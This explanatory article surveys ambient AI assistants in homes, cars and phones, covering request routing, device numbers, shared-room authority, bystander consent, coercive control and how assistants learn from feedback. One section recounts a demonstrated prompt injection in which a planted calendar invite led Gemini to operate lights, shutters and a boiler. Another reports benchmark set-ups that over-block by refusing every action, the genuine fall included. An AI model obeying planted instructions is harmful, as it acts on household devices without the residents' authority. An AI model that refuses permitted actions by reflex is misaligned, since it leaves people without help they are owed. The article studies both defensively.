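# Ambient AI in homes, cars and phones: how networked assistants learn from users, and how faults spread and are overseen

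## What ambient assistants are and where they are used

An ambient assistant is an AI assistant built into an everyday device or space, where it senses its surroundings and can act without anyone opening it like an app. Examples include Amazon's Alexa in a kitchen speaker and Google's Gemini in a car dashboard, and manufacturers now put similar software into televisions, phones, watches and glasses. Most of these assistants depend on a network. The device supplies the microphones and switches, while a company's data centre usually does the heavy computing for millions of devices. What one assistant learns from the people around it can therefore reach assistants in other homes, and faults can spread the same way.

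### From ubiquitous computing to language models

Mark Weiser, chief technologist of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto (PARC), coined the phrase "ubiquitous computing" around 1988. He expected people to live among many computers of different sizes and to stop noticing them, and PARC built prototypes the size of a palm, a notepad and a wall. The artist Natalie Jeremijenko made another there, a string that hung from a small motor on the office network and twitched with the network's traffic. Weiser used the term "calm technology" for devices like this, which people could read at a glance or ignore.

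The term "ambient intelligence" came a decade later, from the consumer electronics business. In 1998 the board of Philips Research commissioned workshops on what household devices might become by 2020. Eli Zelkha and colleagues at Palo Alto Ventures ran the workshops and coined the term. They imagined electronics that would recognise who was present, adapt to that person's habits and anticipate their wishes. Philips opened a laboratory for the idea in 2002, and the European Commission included the idea in its research programme. Critics worried about privacy and about the power such systems would give large organisations.

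Amazon launched Alexa in 2014, but according to *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, people used it mostly to set timers, get sports scores and play music. Voice assistants of that generation matched requests against commands that programmers had prepared, and they tended to fail on anything else, including much ordinary speech. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, cope with much looser phrasing. Perez's *GM Is Turning OnStar Into An AI Assistant For Your Car* describes a car assistant, announced by General Motors (GM) in October 2026, that adjusts the climate control when a driver says "It's getting warm in here" without giving a command. Amazon also built the current version of Alexa, Alexa+, on language models from its own Nova family and from the AI company Anthropic.

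### Models, memory and fleets

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output, such as a reply. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large language model has billions of them. Answering a question does not change the weights. If an assistant brings up a child's nut allergy a month after a parent mentioned it, it probably read this from its memory, which consists of stored notes about a user or past tasks. A user can delete a note more cleanly than anyone can remove a single fact from the weights.

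Large models need more computing power than a speaker has, so makers run them in the cloud, on data-centre computers that the device reaches over the internet. With on-device processing, a chip in the speaker, phone or car runs the model. This avoids the round trip to a data centre and can keep personal data on the device, but the model has to be smaller. Many products combine the two. In *Galaxy Unpacked* (2026), the presentation of its new phones, Samsung described a "Personal Data Engine" that works on the device, and showed Google's Gemini carrying out longer tasks on the same phones.

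An update is new software, or a new set of weights, that a maker sends to devices people already own. With a cloud service the maker may not need to send anything, because once its engineers swap the model in the data centre, every speaker that uses it can behave differently from the next request onward. Updates also reach old hardware. Morgan (2026) reported in *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live* that Google was bringing Gemini Live, a mode for open-ended spoken conversation, to its first-generation Home speakers, a line that dates from 2016. One release can change several things at once. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that Google's second November update for its home assistant fixed faults in follow-up commands and in stopping music, and made the assistant's storytelling more expressive. By then Google had also finished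 rolling out faster responses to common household commands.

A fleet is all the devices that share a model, an update channel or a store of learned material, so it can include devices from different brands. GM's cars use Gemini, and IBTimes UK's *Your Next Galaxy Phone Will Be Smarter Than Ever* reports that Samsung's Galaxy AI features do too. A Samsung phone and a Chevrolet may therefore belong to the same fleet without their owners knowing. It is hard to judge how closely this links them, because each manufacturer can choose a different version of Gemini and add its own instructions. A fault in the phone might not appear in the car.

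### The path of a request

Suppose someone in a kitchen says "Alexa, lock the back door and turn the heating down" to an Echo Dot, Amazon's small speaker. The request usually takes roughly the following route, though the details differ between products.

1. The microphones pick up sound all the time. The speaker holds the last few seconds in a buffer and keeps overwriting it, so at this stage nothing lasts.

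2. A small model on the device checks the buffer for the wake word, here "Alexa". GM's assistant has "Hey, OnStar", as Dnistran, in *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq*, reports, and Samsung's glasses have a button on the frame. Some devices also use conversation detection, which tries to pick out speech meant for the assistant. When Amazon (2026) announced its new Alexa devices in October, it credited a chip in the latest Echo Dot with sharpening this detection and filtering out background noise. A false alarm here sends private talk on to the next step.

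3. The speaker sends the audio to the cloud, where speech-recognition software interprets it. The first lasting record can arise at this point, since the company can store the recording, a transcript or both. How long it does so depends on its policy and the user's settings.

4. The cloud service adds context, such as the list of devices in the house and any relevant notes from memory, and selects a model. Alexa+ routes each request to the model or service best suited to the task, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, which lists Nova and Anthropic's Claude among the models available. If the exchange contains something worth keeping, the service may write a new note to memory, and that makes a second record.

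5. The model produces a tool call, a short structured message that names an action and its details: "lock", "back door". The model itself operates nothing. Other software receives the message and carries it out. Amazon bundles such connections into what it calls experts, which can also work on the web, for instance to find and book someone to repair a kitchen appliance.

6. The command reaches the lock and the thermostat. The newest Echo Dot contains a smart-home hub, so it can connect to compatible locks and thermostats directly. Other locks take commands through their own manufacturer's servers, and then a second company may hold a log of when the door opened and closed.

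Deleting the voice recording may well leave the note in memory and the lock's log untouched. Cameras add images to these records. An assistant or its maker can later learn from all of them.

### Devices sold, devices eligible, people using them

Makers publish very large numbers, which need careful reading. AWS says there are over 600 million Alexa devices. In January 2026 Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, said that 97% of the devices the company had ever shipped could run Alexa+, according to the technology magazine Stuff. That would be about 580 million of the 600 million. The devices that cannot run it include the first two generations of the Echo speaker.

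The number of people is much less certain. In October Amazon spoke of "hundreds of millions of customers" using "the new Alexa experiences", and Amazon (2026) had made nearly the same claim in its July financial results. Neither statement separates people who talk to a speaker from people who type into a shopping app. In May Amazon merged Rufus, its shopping chatbot, with Alexa+ to form Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon said requires no Echo device. Retail Dive (2026) reported that more than 350 million shoppers had used the service over the previous twelve months, including months when it was still Rufus. If Amazon counts these shoppers in its total, they could make up most of it. A firmer figure for Alexa+ itself is the "tens of millions" who joined its early-access programme before it opened to all US customers, though joining doesn't mean they use it every day.

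Samsung's mobile chief, TM Roh, said in July that 800 million devices would have Galaxy AI by the end of 2026. This forecast refers to cumulative shipments, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Galaxy AI Devices to Reach 800 Million in Cumulative Shipments This Year* (2026), so it includes phones that have since broken and phones whose owners never use the AI features. A separate Samsung figure puts the number of people who use Galaxy phones at over 1.2 billion, according to Shaik (2026) in *Over 1.2 billion people use Galaxy phones worldwide*. Together, the two figures suggest that at least a third of those people have no Galaxy AI phone yet, but they don't show how many people use the assistant.

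Carmakers mostly report how many vehicles are eligible for an assistant. In April 2026 GM announced that it was bringing Gemini to "millions of vehicles". The total is about four million in the United States, from model year 2022 on (The Next Web, *GM brings Google Gemini to four million vehicles*). An over-the-air update replaces the older Google Assistant with Gemini, so owners do not have to visit a dealer (CBT News, *GM deploys Google Gemini AI to 4 million vehicles*). By November the rollout had reached Mexico, for models from 2023 on (Periódico Zócalo, *GM integra la IA Gemini en sus autos en México*). Volvo prepared its cars for Gemini with the largest over-the-air update in its history (TechInsights, *Volvo Global Software Update Sets Stage for Google Gemini Rollout*, 2026). Polestar began its rollout on April 30, at first only for US customers with Google accounts set to US English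 (S&P Global, *Polestar starts rolling out Gemini in models with Google built-in*, 2026). Such a language requirement can make the number of eligible cars much smaller than the number on the road.

GM's own assistant, which GM fine-tuned (trained further) on its vehicle data, is separate from Gemini. GM plans to introduce it in the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq, then in the GMC Sierra and Chevrolet Silverado pickups.

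Wearable and handheld products are newer. Samsung announced its smart glasses for autumn 2026. Its latest watch draws on a health service with 77 million users, though that figure does not show how many people talk to an assistant. Amazon's new tablets have Alexa+ built in, with hands-free live sessions (Keith, 2026, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*).

The number of eligible devices is the better guide to how far a faulty release could spread, because an update can change an eligible device even if nobody speaks to it. The number of active users is more useful for estimating how much an assistant could learn and how many people would notice the fault.

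### How they differ from a chatbot in a browser

An ambient assistant and an ordinary chatbot may use the same underlying model. The differences between them come from where the assistant is used. Amazon, for example, offers Alexa+ on speakers and also on a website, where it is an ordinary chatbot.

An ambient assistant has sensors that run continuously, or at least can, whereas a browser chatbot works mainly from what its user types or uploads. Samsung's Galaxy Watch9 tracks five bodily measurements overnight to establish what is normal for its wearer, and each morning it flags large deviations in heart rate. Amazon's Echo Studio with Home Camera can recognise a cereal box that someone holds up, and it lets the owner view the room remotely. A speaker's microphones are always on, but most of what they pick up should never leave the buffer.

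Ambient assistants also act on physical things. They can unlock doors and change the heating, and GM's can open the glove box and the charging port. A wrong tool call can therefore leave a door unlocked, whereas a wrong answer on a screen usually does harm only if somebody believes it. This is the least clear of the differences from chatbots, because chatbots increasingly act too, and much of what phone assistants do is purely digital. On Samsung's new folding phones, for example, Gemini can handle tasks across more than 40 apps, including booking restaurants and event tickets. Samsung says that only agents Android has verified in advance may automate tasks on its devices, and that each needs the user's explicit permission.

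That safeguard is designed for one user, but a kitchen has several. A browser session normally belongs to whoever logged in, whereas a speaker picks up the whole family, guests and the television, and a car assistant picks up passengers. Some of these people are bystanders, people whom an assistant senses or affects but who did not choose or set it up. Nobody asked them when the owner tapped "allow". Speaking to the device also requires no login, so unless it can tell voices apart, a visitor can trigger the same tool call as the owner.

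## Who gives the orders in a shared room

Authority over an assistant is the right to have it carry out an instruction, or to make it stop, in a particular matter. A parent might have authority over the front-door lock, while a teenager has it only over the lights in one bedroom. The question of who has authority seldom arises with a browser chatbot, because it has a single user. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed for one person but placed among several people. They note that the standard chat format has a single slot for human input, and that training aims for a reply that suits this one user.

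### Four roles in one kitchen

An assistant in a kitchen involves people in four roles, rather than a single user. The owner set up the device and controls its account. The present speaker is whoever is talking to it now. The person affected lives with the result of an action, like someone asleep upstairs when the heating goes off. The fourth role covers guests and other bystanders. One person can have several roles. For example, a babysitter who asks for music is both a speaker and a bystander.

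People's claims on the assistant depend on their role. An owner can reasonably decide which devices it may operate. A speaker's request shows what they want, but not that they are entitled to it. Anyone affected deserves a warning or a say before the assistant acts, and a bystander has reason to object to being recorded even if the assistant does nothing else.

Suppose a six-year-old asks a smart speaker to unlock the front door. The parent owns the device, the child gives the order, and everyone in the house is affected. At three in the morning the assistant should probably refuse. If the kitchen is on fire, it should unlock the door at once. If the child is standing outside in the rain after school, the answer depends on what the parents have arranged. A rule that only adults can unlock doors would keep the door locked during the fire, while a rule that accepts any voice would unlock it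 for the child at night and for anyone who shouts through the letterbox. An inside handle that works without the assistant would let people out in a fire.

Chen and colleagues report studies in which assistants serving several people followed the person with less authority or settled conflicting requests inconsistently. Little of this research comes from homes. Of the 118 risks catalogued in their review, 31 arose in organisations and only six in households and families.

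An assistant must detect that two people are speaking before it can decide which of them takes priority. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Still Between Us?*, using recordings in which a second person interrupts the first. For example, one person asks whether to order the new pasta, and another says no, let's have the usual. A model that relies only on the words will probably treat this as one person changing their mind. The team decided in advance which interruptions a model should take into account, such as a useful correction, and which it should ignore. Five existing speech models handled the interruptions as specified in 19% to 24% of cases. A model that the team trained for this task did so in 83% of cases, but in only 60% on a set of 100 recordings of real voices.

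The existing models scored low partly because nobody had explained the scheme to them, but explaining it helped little. When Lee and colleagues told one of them that several people were in the room and how to treat the second speaker, its score rose from 24% to 37%, mainly because it began to ignore the second voice in all cases. An early version of the team's own model also reported an interruption in 86% of recordings where one person spoke all the words. It had learned to rely on wording typical of interruptions and made little use of changes in the voice. After the team added training examples with the same sentences in a single voice, the rate fell to 16%.

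### Commands from the television

A television has none of the four roles. If an actor in a drama says "unlock the door", nobody in the room is asking for anything, but the sound reaches the microphone much as an owner's voice would. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "ambient prompt injection" for cases where an assistant mistakes something in its surroundings, such as television speech, text on a screen or a conversation between two people, for a command from its user. Prompt injection is usually associated with an attacker. An attacker could exploit the ambient kind too, but it can also happen by accident.

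Zhang and colleagues tested for this with 19 scenarios set in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Two used still pictures to check whether a model could tell an empty room from an occupied one. The other 17 were acted video clips, each paired with an action the system might take, and the main scores cover only these. The right response was not to act in 14 of the clips and to act in the other three, two with clear commands and one with a real fall. Some scenes came in pairs that differed only in the detail that determined the right response, such as whether a person had fallen or was holding a yoga pose.

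Accuracy, the share of clips that a system gets right, is a poor guide here. Because 14 of the 17 clips require no action, a system that blocks every action scores 82%. It would score even higher in a real home, where hardly anything people say is a command. If one sentence in a thousand were a command, it would score 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured two rates. The unsafe-execution rate is the share of the 14 no-action clips in which the system acted anyway, and the safe-completion rate is the share of the other three in which it acted correctly.

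| System | Acted wrongly (of 14) | Acted when needed (of 3) | Correct decisions (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Vision model, two versions | 0–1 | 0 | 12–13 |
| Vision model with speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Audio-visual model, three versions | 0–1 | 0 | 1–3 |
| Vote among three runs | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Arbitration between two models | 1 | 1 | 11 |
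| Blocking everything | 0 | 0 | 14 |

Conventional detectors, which respond to a wake word, a body posture or a phrase on a screen, acted in all 17 clips. The multimodal models, which are language models that also take in images or sound, rarely acted. Eight of the nine set-ups acted wrongly at most once, but only one of the nine completed any action the scene called for. All nine missed the fall, and showing the vision model more frames did not help.

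Some of the caution was only apparent. The audio-visual model asked the user what to do in at least 14 of the 17 clips, but when the team repeated one version with five different random seeds, its decision changed in 16 of the 17. The set-up with the most correct decisions used separate model calls to check who was being spoken to, whether the action was safe and whether anyone had authorised it, but it blocked every action, including the response to the fall.

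The test is too small to give reliable rates. An assistant that completes half of all genuine commands would miss three in a row one time in eight. One that acts wrongly in a tenth of such scenes would get through 14 of them without a mistake about 23% of the time. The researchers wrote, acted and labelled the scenes themselves, and ran most set-ups once. They noted what a typical detector would do instead of running one, and real detectors sometimes fail to fire. The models were fairly small, with 30 billion weights for the vision model and 7 billion for the audio-visual one. The larger models that companies run in data centres may well do better.

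Zhang and colleagues argue for combining the two approaches, because choosing the better of the detectors and the vision model for each clip would give 16 correct decisions out of 17. This is weak evidence, since choosing the same way between a system that always acts and one that never does would give 17. Their more specific proposal looks sounder. A motion sensor or radar would raise the alarm for a possible fall, and the model would filter out false alarms.

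### Instructions from outside the house

A command can also come from someone who was never in the room. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes a demonstration in a Tel Aviv flat, where three security researchers used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini turn off the lights, raise the shutters and start the boiler. The invitation contained instructions that Gemini read when the researchers asked it to summarise their week. Sending the invitation gave no one authority over the lights, but the request for a summary came from someone who had that authority, and Gemini already had permission to operate the devices.

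Google said no malicious hacker had used the weakness. The researchers had reported it in February 2025, and Google introduced several fixes, including more requests for confirmation before Gemini acts and software that looks for suspicious instructions. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told Wired that real attacks of this kind were "exceedingly rare". Wen also said the researchers had changed a default setting on who can add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of their 14 attacks had also worked through an email subject line or a document title.

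Google lists user confirmation among five layers of defence for Gemini. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says further training made Gemini better at disregarding planted instructions, but gives no success rates. He also says prompt injection can't be solved once and then left alone. Confirmation works quite well against an outsider, since the question goes to somebody in the house. It is less effective with a child at the door, who can say yes as easily as an adult.

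### When nobody gives a clear order

People also hint at what they want without giving a command. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, one speaker complains that the dining room feels like a steamer. The assistant has to work out that the speaker wants the room cooler and find a device that can cool it, or else ask. The test has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices, and its developers ran 13 models on it.

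Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 92.0% of tasks with ambiguous requests when it could inspect the home step by step, and in 72.7% when it had to answer at once from a summary. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 91.3% and 61.3%. Much of the difficulty with ambiguous requests therefore seems to come from not checking the home. Standing automations, such as lighting the staircase whenever a sensor detects movement, were hard either way. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 64.0% of them right with inspection and 70.7% without. Success rates also fell as the homes grew larger. We can learn little about authority from these scores, because each task has only one user whose wishes count, while people sharing a real room may want different temperatures.

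Sometimes no one is speaking at all, and the question is whether the assistant should speak up or act by itself. Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SmartBench*, gave models records from homes where something might be wrong, such as a heater and an air conditioner running together, a lock left open while everyone is out, or a tap that nobody turned off. Half of the 4,400 samples were normal. The main score was F1, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are right, with recall R, the share of real problems found:

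F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On snapshots of a single moment, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 79.3%. On sequences of events over time, the best was Gemini 2.5 Pro with an F1 of 67.6%, but it also raised the alarm on 78.2% of normal sequences. Its F1 was barely better than the 66.7% a model would get by raising an alarm for every sample, which would give a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. GPT-5 scored only 57.1%. It gave false alarms on just 22.2% of normal sequences but missed about half the real problems. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may have improved, but on these results it would be unwise to let an assistant call an ambulance or lock a door unasked.

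### People who never accepted the terms

A guest may notice a camera on the kitchen shelf and object to it. The guest has no claim to control the owner's device, but does have a claim over pictures of their face and recordings of what they say. Whatever the law requires, it is unclear what consent could mean for someone who never accepted any terms.

The owner might consent for everyone who comes in, much as a host decides about music or smoking. That is simple, but visitors may not know there is anything to object to. Alternatively, staying in the room after a clear notice might count as agreement. This is fair to a dinner guest, who can leave, but much less fair to a cleaner who would lose the job by leaving or a child who lives there. Or each person could consent or refuse individually. But to honour a refusal automatically, the assistant would probably have to recognise the person who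 refused, perhaps from a stored voice pattern, and so keep data on someone who wanted none kept. Chen and colleagues raise the related worry that keeping each person's information separate can mean storing more data that identifies them.

Another approach is to leave bystanders out of the recording. Some of the systems reviewed capture only the owner's voice or filter out other speakers. One system for headsets crops images and asks the user, but not the other people in the picture, to confirm before it sends them to the cloud.

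A rule that lets anyone in the room switch the camera off would also let a burglar do so. For a camera that guards an empty house, the rule could perhaps apply only while the owner is at home.

Device makers answer these worries with indicator lights, voice profiles and guest modes. A light can show that a device is listening or recording, but not where the recording goes, and it helps only people who can see it and know what it means. In their review of 58 studies, Chen and colleagues list visible recording signals and bystander opt-outs as measures researchers have proposed, not as ones the studies had put into practice. The review starts in 2022 and leaves out industry reports, so it may miss older work on camera lights. Some guidance for wearables relies on the wearer to warn people nearby, but earlier research cited in the review questions how reliably wearers do this.

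A voice profile is a stored pattern of someone's voice that an assistant compares with what it hears. It can stop a visitor from opening the owner's calendar, but it doesn't help a visitor who would rather not be heard. In *VoxPrivacy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether speech models can use a person's voice to control access to private information without separate software. In the test, one person tells the model something in confidence, and later either the same person or someone else asks about it. Most of the open models did about as well as chance at deciding whether to answer. Stronger closed models still fell short when they had to infer that the information was private. Most of the test used synthetic voices, but recordings by 18 volunteers confirmed the failures.

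Software outside the model can check the speaker's voice each time someone speaks, as Siri does. Wang and colleagues object that this either requires every speaker to register in advance or separates people's histories so strictly that a family loses much of the benefit of sharing an assistant. Either drawback seems acceptable for a door lock.

A guest mode typically limits what an assistant saves, or how much of the owner's personal data it uses, while visitors are there. The owner has to remember to switch it on. Chen and colleagues don't list any tests of a guest mode.

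### When the owner is the danger

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour by which one person dominates another, usually a partner, through monitoring, isolation and rules about daily life. An abuser can use a home assistant's ordinary features to do this. Suppose one partner set everything up and holds the administrator account. From work, that person can look through the kitchen camera, check when the front door opened, turn the heating down and change who is allowed to unlock the door. These commands genuinely come from the owner's account and in the owner's voice, so a voice profile would accept them, and any request for confirmation would go to the person giving the orders. The partner at home may have lived there for years and paid half the rent, yet have no authority in the software.

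The closest evidence in Chen and colleagues' review comes from shared chatbot accounts. People who shared an account checked each other's histories to see whether everyone kept to the rules, and could later use someone's private questions about a quarrel to confront them. Users responded by leaving out sensitive details, deleting their histories or moving to private accounts. Parents inspected their children's prompts and sometimes required them to ask permission before using the chatbot. None of this is abuse in itself, and the parents of a young child have good reasons to look, but it shows how readily people use such records to watch each other. These studies don't show how often abusers exploit locks, cameras and thermostats.

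Possible remedies tend to help abusers as well as protect their partners. An assistant could alert everyone in the home whenever somebody views the camera remotely or changes a setting. That would expose secret watching, but it would also tell an abuser that the partner had just changed a password. A log of commands might later serve as evidence, but until then the abuser could use it to monitor the partner. Requiring two adults to approve any change to the locks would restrain a controlling partner, but after a separation it would also let that partner stop the other from locking them out.

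Manual controls, such as a lock that turns, a shutter over the camera or a dial on the thermostat, avoid some of these problems. Letting residents leave the shared account and take their data with them, without the administrator's permission, would also avoid some of them. A resident who is afraid of the administrator may still not dare to close the shutter.

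## How an assistant learns from its user

Suppose an assistant lowers the heating to 16°C at eleven every night, and on most nights somebody gets up at one and turns it back to 19°C. After two weeks the assistant leaves the heating alone. The family would probably say it had learned. The assistant may have written a note to its memory, software may have changed the weights in the family's own copy of the model, or the maker may have collected overrides like these and used them to train its next release. People call all three learning, but they differ in how far a mistake can spread and how easily anyone can correct it.

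### Notes, weights and data for the maker

| | Writing to memory | Changing a local copy's weights | Sending data to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Stored text about the user | Numbers in one household's copy of the model | The maker's records now, perhaps the shared model later |
| Who can inspect it | The user, if the product shows its notes | Nobody can read it, but engineers can test the behaviour | The user sees some of the records, and only the maker sees the training |
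| How to undo it | Edit or delete the note | Restore an earlier copy | Delete the record before training. Afterwards the maker has to correct the model |
| Whom it affects | People who share the account or device | People who use that copy | Potentially everyone whose device uses the shared model |

In the first case, the assistant might store the sentence "The family likes 19°C at night" and read it whenever it plans the heating. If someone turned the heating up only because a baby had a cold, a parent can find the sentence and delete it, and the assistant goes back to 16°C. Until then, it keeps the house at 19°C at night even for people who sleep badly in a warm room and never touched the dial.

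In the second case, a program trains the family's copy of the model on the past fortnight's records, which makes the assistant more likely to leave the heating on. The habit is stored in the model's weights, so it can't be deleted like a written sentence. The training may also have side effects, such as heating the house while the family is on holiday. Restoring the copy from two weeks earlier would remove the habit, along with everything else the assistant had learned since. Some systems store what they learn in an adapter, a small set of extra weights kept separate from the original model. An adapter is easy to remove, but only as a whole.

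In the third case, nothing changes at home at first. The overrides join records from other homes, and engineers may or may not train on them. If enough families made the same overrides, a later release might keep bedrooms warmer in homes where nobody wanted that. Deleting the records afterwards would not change the release. Amazon says in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* that after deleting a user's data it "may continue to retain and use the systems trained on your data".

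### What a reaction shows

Feedback is explicit when users state an opinion of what the assistant did, for instance by pressing a thumbs-down button or saying "that's too cold". It is implicit when software infers their opinion from what they do next. Turning the heating back up, for example, is fairly clear evidence that somebody wanted the room warmer at that moment, but it doesn't show who, or whether they will want the same at another time of year.

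Nights when nobody touches the thermostat are harder to interpret. The family may be comfortable or away, or the person who used to get up to adjust it may have given up and fetched a blanket. A program that counted every such night as a success would sometimes treat a setting as comfortable when the house was empty or someone was cold.

In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logs from deployed shopping assistants. They started with conversations that ended in a purchase, then used shoppers' replies to suggestions, such as complaints that a suggestion ignored something they had already said. They discarded cases where the shopper changed the subject or gave up, because these reveal little about the suggestion's quality. This avoids some wrong lessons, but it also leaves out shoppers who gave up because the suggestions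 were poor. Clear approval can also mislead, since people sometimes approve of the wrong thing.

### Asking first and being corrected afterwards

An assistant can reduce guesswork by asking the user questions. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, PAHF, that works entirely through memory. When a request arrives, the assistant searches its notes about that user. If the notes don't make clear what the user wants, it asks a question and stores the answer before acting. If it gets the task wrong, the user corrects it and the assistant rewrites the note. With the heating, it might ask on the second night whether 19°C is for this week or the whole winter.

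The researchers, from Meta and two universities, tested PAHF on simulated people, 40 with household tasks such as fetching a drink and 20 in an online shop. After the assistant had learned these people's preferences, they changed the preferences and let it learn again. After each round of learning, they tested the assistant without feedback, so it could rely only on its notes. The table shows the percentage of tasks the assistant got right.

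| Method | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asking beforehand | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Correction afterwards | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

When preferences changed in the household tasks, the assistant that only asked beforehand did worse than one with no notes. It stopped asking because it seemed to have every answer in its old notes. In the same way, an assistant could keep a house warm for a sick baby after the baby has recovered. Correction accounts for most of the benefit in these tests, and asking adds between 0.5 and 3.4 percentage points. Asking helps more at the start, when it prevents mistakes the user would otherwise have to correct.

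Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on how fast mistakes accumulate. Suppose there are T requests, a share γ of them unclear, and the user's preferences change K times. The assistant asks k questions about each unclear request, each with m equally likely answers. Leaving out constant factors, the expected number of mistakes is at most

K + γT / m^k

If 200 of 1,000 requests are unclear, asking one question with four possible answers reduces the second term from 200 to 50. The first term depends on the user correcting the first mistake after every change. The simulated users did this reliably, but a tired parent who fetches a blanket instead of correcting the assistant leaves the outdated note in place.

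### Learning when to speak up

In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case for feedback, an assistant that offers unrequested help. Their desktop assistant, Coco, has an observer, a model that watches the screen and decides when to make a suggestion. The observer runs on the user's computer, and the screenshots stay there. Coco counts a suggestion as a success if the user accepts it and a failure if they reject it.

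With only those signals, the observer could avoid failure by never suggesting anything. So Coco also reviews its quiet periods for signs that the user had needed help, such as the user repeating an operation or turning to an AI tool. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these signs suggest a possible need but don't confirm that the user wanted to be interrupted.

Ten people used Coco at their ordinary work for a week. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six people received no suggestions they rated as helpful on the first day, but all six received some later. These results are encouraging, but all ten people used the adaptive version, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from people getting used to Coco. The researchers also told participants to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so the study doesn't show how well Coco would learn from implicit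 feedback alone. And it counted a missed need only when the participant asked for help, which probably inflated the scores.

In a separate test with simulated users, adaptation raised the same model's F1 from 0.186 to 0.483. But the observer also interrupted in 25% of the moments when no help was needed, up from 5%. That increase would be hard to ignore in a kitchen, where the assistant interrupts by talking, though Shao and colleagues call it slight.

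During the week-long study, Coco adapted by rewriting the observer's written instructions without changing its weights. This is closer to memory than to retraining, and a person can read what was learned. By the fifth day, the instructions in one researcher's own copy were to help when the user was filling in a "TODO" in a document and to keep quiet when the user was only scrolling. The team also tried training an adapter, which did slightly worse with this model in the simulated test. They recommend that products let users inspect, correct and reset whatever an assistant has learned about them.

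### Retraining on the day's work

Changing the assistant's weights requires examples of the task done correctly, which a record of failed attempts doesn't contain. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) produces these examples while the user is away. A second model rewrites the day's faulty sessions and runs the corrected versions to check that they work. The assistant trains on them, then attempts the tasks again. The second model finds the first wrong step in each attempt and replaces only that step, and the assistant continues from there. Further training rewards successful attempts over failed ones.

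Liu and colleagues tested this on computer tasks for one invented user over four days, with training after each of the first three. The score is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, scaled to 100, which measure completing the task, avoiding wasted steps and following the user's preferences. An assistant with 0.8 on each would score 51. With the smallest model, which has 4 billion weights, Sleep-Time Training scored 40.8. The best competing method scored 21.8, and two methods that stored notes scored about 21. On kinds of task absent from training, Sleep-Time Training scored 26.4 and the best competing method scored 12.8.

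The researchers conclude that the user's preferences are now in the weights, because the score hardly fell, from 40.8 to 39.3, when the requests stopped mentioning any preference. But the scores of the two note-based methods didn't fall, and one of them rose, which weakens this evidence. Much of the improvement could come from getting better at the tasks in general.

A user normally sees one result and comments on it once, if at all. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed around this limit. The system saves the files as they were before the task, and the assistant later attempts the task seven more times, in separate copies of those files. A frozen copy of the original model turns the user's comment into a checklist and grades the seven attempts, and the assistant learns from the differences between them.

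More attempts make it likelier that a good one turns up, but the grader may fail to recognise it. Let G₁ be how far a single attempt falls short of the best possible result on average, and G₇ the same shortfall for the best of seven. If the grader is never wrong by more than ε, apart from a bias shared by all the attempts, then its favourite beats a single attempt on average whenever

G₁ − G₇ > 2ε

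Tan and colleagues tested the method on 1,800 research tasks and 2,000 office tasks, with a simulated user giving feedback. Over the course of the tasks, a small Google Gemma model scored 10.66 points higher than an unchanged copy on research and 4.54 higher on office work. When it trained only on the attempt the user saw, it gained 5.63 points on research and lost 0.44 on office work. A method that wrote reusable skills without changing the model's weights lowered the research score by 1.07 points and the office score by 6.50.

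In a shorter test, the method still beat the unchanged model when feedback had an 80% chance of being misleading, probably because the checklist also draws on the task itself. Drawing on the task would help when users rate a spreadsheet carelessly, but much less with bedroom temperature, where the right setting is whatever the people in the room want.

Both retraining methods need to run a task again from the same starting point. Software can copy a folder of files, but nobody can rerun a night in a real house, so a heating assistant would need a simulation of the house and its occupants. The training also takes a lot of computing power for a household. Sleep-Time Training took about an hour and a half a night on eight data-centre chips, with the smallest model and 20 tasks a day. The second model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, so a home version built the same way would send data about the family's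 day to an outside company.

### Which kinds of learning products use

PAHF, Coco and the two retraining methods are research prototypes, and only Coco's developers tested their system with real users. Consumer assistants mainly store information in memory and send data to the maker. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, Alexa may store a user's preference for Thai food and use it when recommending restaurants. Google lets eligible Gemini users read and edit a summary of what the assistant has stored about them.

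Some assistants also adapt locally. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* mentions personalised speech recognition models that can use information on the device to become more accurate. These models help a phone recognise its owner's words but don't decide how it responds. Retraining a language model every night for a single household still seems confined to research.

### What makers keep and what users can refuse

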